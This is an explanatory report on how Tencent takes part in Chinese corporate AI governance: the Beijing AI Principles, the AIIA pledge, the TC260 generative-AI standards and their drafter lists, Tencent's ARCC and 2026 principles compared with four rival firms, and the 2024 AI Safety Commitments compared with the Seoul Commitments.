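# Tencent in Chinese corporate AI governance: principles, standards and industry commitments

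## Which bodies write China's shared AI principles and standards, and what part does Tencent play?

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It runs WeChat, which many people in China use for messages and payments, and develops the Hunyuan family of AI models. It proposed its own AI principles in 2018 and belongs to industry groups that issue principles and pledges on behalf of their members. The most comparable companies are Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), and Megvii and SenseTime, which both began with image and face recognition.

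A company's name on an AI governance document may mean that its staff helped write it, or only that the company belongs to the group that published it. The difference matters for Tencent because most of the documents that carry its name are not the ones with the most force.

### Four kinds of document

Company principles have the least force, because a company writes them alone and can change them alone. Tencent's principle that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable (ARCC) is an example. Shared pledges have a little more force, since competitors and often a ministry can see when a signatory breaks one, but no court enforces them.

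The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue national standards after a technical committee has organised the drafting. Standards with the prefix GB/T are recommended, while those with the prefix GB are mandatory. Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issue binding rules under national law, and these rank above the standards. For example, the CAC's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), issued with three other agencies, requires online services to label AI-generated content.

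The difference between a recommended standard and a mandatory one is less clear than their prefixes suggest, because a company must file its model with the CAC before launching a chatbot to the public in China. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, the model has to meet the regulator's standards to pass. The national standard on generative AI services is only recommended (GB/T), but its introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes. Tencent, like any company that wants its chatbot online, therefore has good reason to treat the standard as a requirement, whether or not it helped write it.

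The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in all of these documents, is hard to translate because it covers both safety (preventing accidents and harm) and security (protection against attack and political threats). *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the national standard by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. According to its translator's note, the Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET mostly chose "safety" because it judged that the drafters were thinking more of accidents and unforeseen problems than of deliberate sabotage.

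Neither "safety" nor "security" conveys the political meaning of *anquan*. CSET observed in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, its translation of a draft standard, that *anquan* there covered people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China in an unflattering light. When a Chinese company promises *anquan*, a reader can't tell from the word alone which of these it means.

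### The Beijing AI Principles

The best-known shared text from China's early work on AI ethics came from Beijing's research institutes. In November 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute meant to bring universities and companies together. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from a project that follows Chinese technology policy, lists Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi as corporate backers, along with Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

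Tencent, Alibaba and SenseTime are not on DigiChina's list. Tencent's absence means little, because DigiChina was giving examples of influential Beijing institutions and Tencent is based in Shenzhen.

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. The lead drafter was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety. According to the release note attached to the principles, several universities and state research institutes endorsed the text that day, as did an industry alliance, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA).

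Tencent is connected to the principles through that last endorsement. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) that the bodies that jointly unveiled the principles included "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". Xinhua didn't name the league, but it is presumably AITISA, the only industry alliance in the release note.

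It is unclear whether Tencent helped write the text. A lead drafter implies other drafters, but the release note doesn't identify them, and neither the note nor Xinhua credits any company with drafting. Only endorsement is documented, and it came from a league to which Tencent belonged, which is weaker evidence than a signature from Tencent itself.

The fifteen principles fall into three groups. Seven concern research and development. Under these, developers should serve humanity, respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, control risks, reduce bias, and make systems more transparent and easier to audit. One of the seven encourages open platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies", a slightly surprising position for a league of platform companies. Three principles concern use. Under these, people who operate AI systems should understand them well enough to avoid misuse, and people affected by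 the systems should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Both groups should have access to training.

The remaining five are about governance. They call for caution with applications that could displace many workers, cooperation across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that keep pace with the technology, and more detailed guidelines in each field of application. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task) and of superintelligence. This was early for a text backed by the state and large companies. But it only calls for research, and the companies that endorsed it took on no duty to test for such risks or to stop if they found them.

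DigiChina thought at the time that the principles might guide later regulation, but called them "still vague". They do not specify what an endorser would have to do differently.

### The AI Industry Alliance and its Joint Pledge

Tencent had a more senior position in the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), led the group of institutions that launched the alliance in October 2017. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019), a translation with a short commentary, says the alliance "appears to be a pseudo-official organization". That seems right, because companies fill the alliance's seats but CAICT provides its secretariat.

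By mid-2019 the AIIA had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 council vice-chairs. Tencent was one of the vice-chairs, as were Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and a few leading universities. (New America gave only a partial list, so the absence of Megvii and SenseTime from it settles nothing.)

On 31 May 2019, six days after the Beijing AI Principles came out, the AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry and invited comments until the end of June. Much of it overlaps with the Principles on human dignity, fairness, privacy and openness, but its eighteen articles are closer to the daily work of a company. Signatories would keep their systems under human supervision so that people could promptly take over if they began to lose control. They would also be able to reproduce and explain a system's decisions. They would settle who is responsible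 at each stage from research to operation, so that the responsible party could be found quickly after harm occurs, and explore insurance to spread the risk. They would also carry out ethics reviews, help write technical standards, and retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced.

Unlike the Beijing text, the draft has no clause on superintelligence. Its closest provision is a general promise to keep researching the potential risks of AI as it develops.

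Tencent's vice-chair seat puts it in the upper tier of the AIIA, which the draft pledge made responsible for writing, revising and interpreting the pledge. Tencent has no demonstrated link this close to the Beijing principles. The seat does not show that Tencent proposed any of the pledge's articles, and New America noted that it was unclear whether all members would sign a final version. Firmer evidence from the alliance came later, when Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitments that the AIIA issued in December 2024.

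Some of what the draft pledge left to self-discipline has since become law. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. It is hard to say whether the 2019 pledge contributed to this. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reported that CAICT was among the bodies planning standards to support the measures. CAICT, the think tank behind the alliance, therefore works on both the voluntary texts and the technical detail of the binding ones.

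### How companies get into the standards committees

Two committees matter most for AI companies. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, oversees national standards on AI security. MIIT's AI standards committee coordinates industry standards, which cover a sector and rank below national ones. The World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a survey of AI standards worldwide, reports that the MIIT committee has eight working groups and more than 500 member organisations.

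TC260's members are organisations, which join through its working groups. Concordia AI, a small consultancy, announced in 2026 that TC260 had admitted it to WG9, the committee's new working group on AI safety, so small organisations can join as well as very large companies.

A particular set of organisations, rather than the whole working group, writes each standard. The foreword usually lists these organisations, followed by the individual drafters without their employers. The organisation that led the work normally comes first. The forewords don't describe how the committee chose the drafters.

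A name on the list is therefore decent evidence that an organisation took part, but it does not show which clauses the organisation wrote or whether it pushed for stricter or looser ones, let alone whether it complies with the final text. A missing name is weaker evidence that an organisation was not involved, because a company can comment on a draft or talk to the regulator directly without being named in the foreword.

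### The generative AI security standard

The standard most relevant to a company like Tencent is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654. TC260 had published a technical document on the subject in February 2024 and a draft standard that May. The final version came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

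It covers a model from training data to public service. Before collecting data from a source, the provider samples it, and if more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the provider must not collect from that source. The provider samples the data again after collection and applies the same threshold. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion. Once the model is running, at least 90 percent of its sampled outputs must be free of the listed risks. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on what they type, and if the provider offers this as a menu option, users should be able to reach it in no more than four clicks.

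An annex lists the 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of individual rights, including privacy and physical or mental health. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The list does not include a model escaping human control.

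A second annex describes how to test for all this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider has some freedom in choosing the rest. Human reviewers and automated tools then each check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the model has to reach the 90 percent mark in both checks.

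A separate test for refusals uses two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 percent in the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by declining to talk about politics.

This annex is for reference only, so the 2,000-question bank is formally a suggested method in a recommended standard. China Media Project describes it as a specific requirement, and a company preparing to file may well see it that way in practice. CSET also doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

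### Tencent on the drafter lists

Tencent is not among the 41 organisations that drafted this standard, and neither are SenseTime and Megvii. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

TC260 produced two companion standards at the same time, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). The second covers the people and tools that label training examples. Tencent is not listed as a drafter of either.

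| Standard | Organisations listed | Tencent | Baidu | Alibaba | SenseTime | Megvii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services (GB/T 45654) | 41 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training data (GB/T 45652) | 28 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data annotation (GB/T 45674) | 41 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelling of AI content (GB 45438) | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

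Size doesn't explain Tencent's absence from the three lists, since far smaller companies are on all of them. Its standing in the industry alliance doesn't explain it either. Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitments, and by China Media Project's count, ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standards. Tencent may have had other channels to the regulator, or it may not have thought the work worth its engineers' time, but the forewords don't show whether either is true.

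By contrast, the foreword to the labelling standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), lists no drafting organisations. It names only the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees internet policy, as the proposer and administrator. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), a law firm's briefing, adds that TC260 and the market regulator finalised the text. Any of the five companies may have contributed, but the published text doesn't show whether they did.

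Tencent's position as a regulated company is much easier to document. The labelling standard is mandatory and applies to services that generate AI content and to platforms that spread it. The height of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that includes a code for the company that generated the content. On 1 September 2025, the day the rules took effect, WeChat introduced new features to comply with them, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025).

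None of these four standards counts as Tencent-led. A state institute or state-backed laboratory comes first on each of the three drafter lists, and the labelling standard has no such list. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's survey, a project led by a CAICT expert, included staff from Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, but nobody from Tencent or Megvii. Tencent's absence from the survey is weak evidence, because a company could easily lead an industry or international standard without volunteering for a survey. However, no AI standard led by Tencent appears in any of these documents.

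TC260 is planning more standards, which will have their own lists of drafters. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The committee identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards. According to AI Safety in China, it wants to prioritize six of them over the following one to two years, probably starting with a basic security framework.

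## How do Tencent's AI principles compare with those of Baidu, Alibaba, Megvii and SenseTime?

A company's own principles are a better guide to its views than a standard with 41 drafters. Tencent has published two sets, ARCC (2018) and the Tencent Responsible AI Principles (2026).

### ARCC

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, proposed in late 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, a World Economic Forum article that recommends Ma's framework to an international audience, gives the date. Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house think tank, then shortened the four principles to the acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark". The institute explains that Noah's Ark preserved human civilisation, and that AI needs an "ethical ark" to develop healthily.

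Si's "available" principle calls for AI to reach as many people as possible, and it also includes human dignity and a duty to find and remove bias. The World Economic Forum article argues that "an available AI is a fair AI".

"Reliable" means that developers test their systems rigorously, protect them against cyberattacks and design them for privacy from the start. It also includes "digital security, physical security, and political security". The institute doesn't define political security, so the phrase is as ambiguous as *anquan*.

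"Comprehensible" offers individuals more than any other part of ARCC. Under it, developers should explain the decisions that AI makes or assists, where appropriate, though they may take their intellectual property into account and don't have to publish their algorithms. People should know a system's purpose and limits, and be able to challenge its decisions and get relief if it harms them.

"Controllable" means that humans keep effective control and that the benefits of a system substantially outweigh its risks. Any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence should serve the interests of humanity. Developers should also "define the boundary of AI application", though ARCC doesn't suggest where the boundary should be. The World Economic Forum article says that fear of human extinction shouldn't stop people from pursuing a better future with new technology.

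Tencent has revised the text at least once. Tencent Research Institute's April 2020 slides, *Tencent AI and ethics*, replace "political" security with "social" security and add that humans take responsibility for AI. The World Economic Forum article also has "political", so that was probably the original wording. The slides give no reason for either change.

ARCC was not meant to be sufficient on its own. Si's institute calls ethics "just the beginning" of a range of rules that runs from social conventions through standards and regulation to criminal and international law.

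### The five principles of 2026

The newer text is much shorter, with five statements of a sentence or two each:

1. AI should always serve humanity.
2. Tencent keeps improving how it governs AI risks, including risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
3. Tencent has a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks during research and development, deployment and operation. It sets "safety red lines" and improves its protective measures over time.
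4. Tencent tells users what its AI can and can't do.
5. Tencent works with the rest of the industry, including on technical standards.

Tencent published these principles on an undated web page and in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), which covers 2025 but came out on 9 April 2026. *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, a separate report on Tencent's social projects, confirms that the company formally issued them in the governance report. Tencent had already written of "upholding responsible AI principles" a year earlier, so it was probably formalising something it already considered its policy.

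The biggest change is that four of the five new principles begin with something Tencent does or has done, whereas ARCC describes what AI in general should be like, and any developer could adopt it. This makes the new principles more useful, at least in theory, for holding the company to account, because the claim that Tencent has a response mechanism is either true or false.

However, the new text offers individuals less. It no longer includes the right to challenge a decision or relief for victims. ARCC called for explanations of particular decisions, but the fourth principle commits Tencent only to explaining what a system can do in general. Some of the difference comes from the new principles being shorter, and the surrounding chapter restores a little. Tencent writes there that it is making its algorithms more explainable and that users can report misconduct, though being able to report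 a problem is weaker than having a right to a remedy.

The principles also no longer mention artificial general intelligence, although Ma, in a letter that opens the social value report, describes the present as a window before such AI arrives.

Neither the principles nor the chapter around them lists the safety red lines. Ma's letter also mentions them without specifying them. It compares AI safety to building a road, which needs guardrails and signs as well as a solid surface. A red line could be a capability Tencent refuses to build, a test score below which it won't release a model, or a category of content its filters block. These would be very different commitments, and an outsider can't tell which Tencent has made.

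The fifth principle is easier to check. Tencent reports that it was a key drafting member for two security testing standards from the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body. One covers generative AI applications and the other covers large language models. Oddly, Tencent is not on the drafter lists of China's own three generative AI standards. Its work with the academy suggests that it was willing to put engineers on standards work, but not on those three Chinese standards.

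### Who applies the principles inside Tencent

The main body is the AI Technical Committee, which sits under a group-level Technical Committee and consists of the AI technical leads from Tencent's business groups. It assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms.

Tencent's technical, security, operational and legal staff jointly review a model's safety and regulatory compliance before launch. Tencent also red-teams its systems. After launch, automated monitoring and manual sampling track accuracy, stability and fairness. Tencent Cloud holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers only the cloud business, not the whole group.

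These procedures are reasonable for a company that uses AI in more than 700 product use cases. Their weak point is the committee's independence, because its members lead AI work in the business groups and Tencent mentions no outside members. Tencent also does not report how many projects the reviews have stopped or changed, which would be the best evidence that the reviews have an effect.

Chinese law may force some changes. The ethics review measures of April 2026 took effect a week before Tencent's report came out. According to a law firm's analysis, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), the measures turn abstract principles into procedures that can be carried out and checked. It isn't clear whether Tencent will make the AI Technical Committee its mandatory ethics committee or set up a new body.

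### The other four companies

Baidu is the hardest to compare because the exact wording of the AI principles its chief executive, Robin Li, put forward in 2018 is harder to establish than that of the other companies' texts. Its general position is clear enough from other statements. The Partnership on AI (2018), an international group that works on the responsible use of AI, announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu had become its first Chinese member. According to the announcement, Baidu believed a company should promote AI vigorously while taking measures to keep it safe and controllable. The announcement cited Baidu's work on self-driving cars, in which "safety and security" was the company's first principle, and its contribution to a safety report published that July.

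In March 2019, Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported a speech to China's top political advisory body in which Li also called for government-led research into AI ethics. Li was asking the state for norms while Tencent was promoting its own, though it would be unfair to read this as a refusal to self-regulate.

Alibaba set up a Technology Ethics Committee in 2022 and gave it six principles: being human-centric, inclusiveness and integrity, safety and reliability, privacy protection, trustworthiness and accountability, and openness and collaboration. *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's news site Alizila, introduced them. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, was the committee's first head and wanted it to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy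 joined staff from Alibaba's research, legal and compliance teams.

The interview gives the principles as short phrases with no subclauses, and most of Cheng's examples come from online retail. In one, a recommendation algorithm that relies on clicks and sales favours shops that already sell a lot, so Alibaba built a special section for new products to help small merchants. This is a real fairness problem, but it is very different from the risks that most people associate with AI safety.

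On 8 July 2019, Megvii published six principles: integrity, human oversight, technical robustness and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data and privacy protection (Megvii, 2019). The integrity principle includes the sentence "we do not weaponize our technologies", the only flat prohibition in any of the five companies' lists. Megvii is also quite specific about human oversight, stating that people should be able to oversee an AI system's decisions and intervene if necessary.

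When Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong later that year, its prospectus contained eight core principles (Dai, *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*). The prospectus also described an ethics committee that briefs the board and a procedure for employees to raise concerns with the committee in confidence. In January 2020, Megvii added a research institute on AI governance (Finet, 2020).

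In Xinmin Weekly (2020), Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, explained the connection with the company's business. When Megvii first brought face recognition to finance, there were no industry standards or laws to follow, so the company developed the technology and worked out how to govern it at the same time. Yin was especially concerned about who owns the rights to images of people's faces, and compared unresolved legal and ethical conflicts to time bombs that could destroy a company. Such self-interest is probably a better reason to expect compliance than a general statement of values, but only where violations are likely to hurt the company.

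SenseTime has published the most. It established an AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020 and that June published a white paper, the Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development, with a Shanghai Jiao Tong University institute. SenseTime says the code contained 12 principles under four headings: AI ethics, AI benefiting people, AI empowering industries and trustworthy AI.

A year later SenseTime condensed its position into three principles: sustainability, a human-centric approach and controllable technology. The table of contents of SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021) briefly explains each one. It describes controllable technology as human responsibility and agile governance. Under sustainability, it calls the right to development the greatest social responsibility and human right. In *Ethical and Responsible AI*, SenseTime also asks everyone to respect differences in history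 and culture between countries. A company could use either the right to development or respect for these differences to justify selling a product that its critics consider harmful.

The committee has internal and external members. SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* explains that the board, or at least two internal members, can nominate the external members, who come from universities, technology companies or think tanks. One of the committee's core tasks is to review product lines for problems with their algorithms, data and effects on society. The latest statement is SenseTime's December 2025 handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册*. In its foreword, the committee's chair, Zhang Wang, describes ethics as part of the company's strategy and daily operations, not merely an added constraint.

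### The five companies side by side

| Company | Core values | Named prohibitions | Responsible body | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | ARCC; since 2026, service to humanity, risk management, incident response, informing users, industry cooperation | None; "safety red lines" not listed | AI Technical Committee | ARCC: human control, and future general AI should serve humanity. 2026 text: misuse and emergencies in general | Annual governance report |
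| Baidu | Safety and controllability | Unknown | Unknown | "Controllability" in general | Contribution to a self-driving safety report, 2018; otherwise unknown |
| Alibaba | Six principles, including privacy, safety and accountability | None in the six | Technology Ethics Committee, with seven outside experts | "Safety and reliability" in general | Unknown |
| Megvii | Six principles in July 2019, eight in its prospectus | Weaponising its technology | Ethics committee that briefs the board | Humans can oversee decisions and intervene | Section of the 2019 prospectus; later reporting unknown |
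| SenseTime | Sustainability, human-centric approach, controllable technology | None in the three | AI Ethics and Governance Committee, with outside members | "Controllable technology", with humans responsible | Annual sustainability reports, plus ethics reports and a handbook |

An "unknown" in the table isn't a "no". Baidu in particular may well have an internal committee and fuller principles.

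All five companies endorse safety and concern for people, and their stated values are so similar that they hardly distinguish one company from another. Their committees differ more. Alibaba and SenseTime included outsiders, while Megvii had its committee report to the board and gave employees a way to file complaints. Tencent describes its review procedures in more detail than Alibaba or Megvii did, but without any of those checks.

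SenseTime is ahead on public reporting. Besides the 2025 handbook, its ethics committee issued an annual governance report in September 2022, and its *2024 Sustainability Report* has a chapter on AI ethics. The amount of reporting doesn't show how candid it is, and a useful report would include cases in which the committee refused approval.

Of the topics in the table, the principles cover loss of control least. ARCC seems unusually forward-looking for a 2018 company text, since it mentioned superintelligence some months before the Beijing AI Principles did. But none of the principles sets a threshold at which a company would stop developing a model, or mentions a catastrophic misuse such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All five companies later signed the AI Safety Commitments, which are separate from their own principles.

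### An example: face recognition in public places

Suppose a customer asks each company for a system that recognises faces on street cameras and tracks people as they move around a city.

Megvii has the most relevant rules. Its ban on weaponising technology probably doesn't apply, because a camera network isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, and the release announcing the ban also advertised Megvii's "smart city" products. The human oversight principle is a better basis for refusing the order, since it forbids AI from trampling on human autonomy, which constant tracking arguably does. If Megvii accepted, its principles would require it to obey the law, test the system extensively, reduce bias, make the system auditable and let humans intervene. The privacy principle protects the personal information of "end users", but the end user here is presumably whoever operates the cameras, so it's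 unclear whether it protects people in the street. An employee with doubts could take them to the ethics committee.

SenseTime's three principles don't rule out the request either, but they require humans to remain responsible, and the company's procedures call for an ethics review. Social impact is one of the three things the committee examines, so it would have to consider the people being tracked as well as the accuracy of the algorithm. The request would be close to SenseTime's normal business. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* lists a smart-city platform among its products and notes that the company became leader of a national working group on face recognition standards in 2019. The committee could restrict such a product, but it would be unlikely to reject the whole category.

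Alibaba's privacy and human-centric principles both count against tracking people without their knowledge, but they don't settle whether a public-safety purpose would justify it. The ethics committee would have to decide, if someone referred the request to it. Baidu's call for safe and controllable AI is less helpful, because a tracking system can work as intended and remain under its operator's control while still oppressing the people it tracks.

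Tencent's position on tracking differs between its texts. ARCC would require privacy by design, protection against data abuse and information about the system's purpose. Anyone the system misidentifies should be able to challenge the result and get relief. These requirements would seriously hinder secret tracking, but ARCC doesn't forbid tracking itself or define which uses are acceptable.

The 2026 principles require Tencent to manage privacy risks and prevent misuse, but don't define misuse. Tencent also promises explanations to users, which raises the same problem as with Megvii's end users. The review before launch would check that the system complied with regulations, so much would depend on what the law allowed. One of Tencent's safety red lines might prohibit the system outright, but the company hasn't published them.

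## What did Tencent promise in December 2024, and what has followed?

On 24 December 2024, Tencent and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, six voluntary promises about how they develop and run AI. Tencent only signed the text; CAICT drafted it and published it through the AIIA, according to CAICT's 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the list of first signatories. Tencent signed through its subsidiary Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. The others were:

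- Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- the language model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm, which are older AI companies
- the security company 360
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

All five companies compared here signed the commitments, so only what each did afterwards could distinguish Tencent from its rivals.

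### The six commitments

Under the first commitment, a signatory appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team, and manages risk from development through deployment. It also defines its own "safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases a model openly. Open release matters for Tencent because anyone can download some of its Hunyuan models, and Tencent can't recall the copies.

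An outsider could check whether a company has named a leader and a team, but the baselines are much harder to verify. The English version calls for "realistic" ones, but the Chinese phrase (符合实际需求) is closer to "suited to actual needs", and each company judges its own needs. Companies don't have to publish their baselines or commit to any action if a model fails to meet them.

The second commitment is to test models before releasing or updating them, using specialists in red-teaming. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with safety and reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Outsiders can test a public model themselves, but they can't see what the company tested before release unless it publishes the results, which it hasn't promised to do.

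"Red-teaming" can also mean less than a foreign reader might expect. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), red-teaming under China's generative AI standards means asking a model questions to check that the answers are "safe" in the broad sense of *anquan*. A company could therefore run the question bank from the national standard and plausibly claim to have kept its red-teaming promise without testing whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

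The third commitment covers data. Signatories promise to guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful or misleading examples in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to users' private information and uploaded files, and stop models from revealing such material without authorisation. Outsiders can sometimes catch a model leaking data, but they cannot confirm that the protections are in place when nothing leaks.

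The fourth commitment applies the same approach to the hardware and software that AI systems run on. Signatories promise to monitor this infrastructure, regularly test it with controlled attacks, and prepare an emergency response with clear responsibilities. A security researcher might find an exposed server from outside, but only the company or an auditor would know whether the regular tests took place.

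The fifth commitment, on transparency, is the easiest to check because it requires public disclosure. Signatories agreed to disclose how they govern safety and what their models can and can't do, and to warn the public of risks, through model documentation, service agreements or other means. However, the commitment sets no minimum level of detail, so a few general sentences in a service agreement might be enough.

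Finally, signatories promise to advance research on frontier safety, assess risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots and other embodied systems, and share their findings with the public. Outsiders can count the papers a company publishes but can't see which findings it withholds. This is the only one of the six commitments that comes close to addressing loss of control of an AI system, and it requires companies to study the problem without setting a point at which they must stop.

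The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text creates no body to carry it out and no penalty for breaking a promise.

### How the text compares with the Seoul Commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies from several countries had made the Seoul Commitments. Both those commitments and the Chinese ones include red-teaming, public information about models' capabilities and limits, and clear responsibility for safety inside the company. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer (2025) found similar and sometimes identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

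The differences are easiest to see by setting the Chinese text beside the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024):

| Topic | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | "Baselines" that each company sets for itself | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted outsiders |
| Risk above the limit | No stated consequence | In the extreme, no development or deployment |
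| Red-teaming | By specialists, before release or update | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | Companies consider their results "as appropriate" and explain their role |
| Training and user data | Poisoning, encryption, access and leaks | No specific duties |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, attack tests and emergency response | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for model weights |
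| Open release | Appropriate safety measures | No specific duties |
| Main publication | Governance measures and model information | A safety framework on severe risks, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The Chinese text is more detailed on everyday security, as Singer also found. The exception is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Seoul signatories specifically promised to protect unreleased weights, while the Chinese signatories promised only to secure their infrastructure in general.

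The most important difference is in what companies have promised to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that no available safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory should already have defined the level of risk it considers intolerable, explained how it chose that level, and given examples. If it can't bring the risk below that level, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. A signatory of the Chinese text should have tested the model and have a process for dealing with risks. But it could release the model without clearly breaking any of the six promises, unless its own baselines rule that out.

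The Chinese text doesn't mention severe threats and lists mostly ordinary commercial uses, so Singer is too generous in describing red-teaming in both texts as a way to identify severe threats. Singer explains the lack of red lines by saying that the government wanted to encourage AI and might have seen them as too restrictive. That is plausible, but no published drafting record exists to test it against.

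Tencent has not joined the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no additions after 7 February 2025, and CAICT also counted 20 signatories in September 2025.

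Tencent has invested in two of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu and MiniMax, but this doesn't bind Tencent to their promises. All three signatories also signed the Chinese text, so companies could sign both. According to Singer, the organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. It isn't known whether Tencent was one of them.

Signing the Seoul commitments would not have guaranteed that Tencent kept them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a guest commentary, judged compliance patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Still, a company can be criticised for failing to publish a safety framework it promised, and Tencent has made no such promise.

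### Did Tencent disclose what it had done?

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references. Both are company policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs, a kind of risk management that the Chinese text leaves vague.

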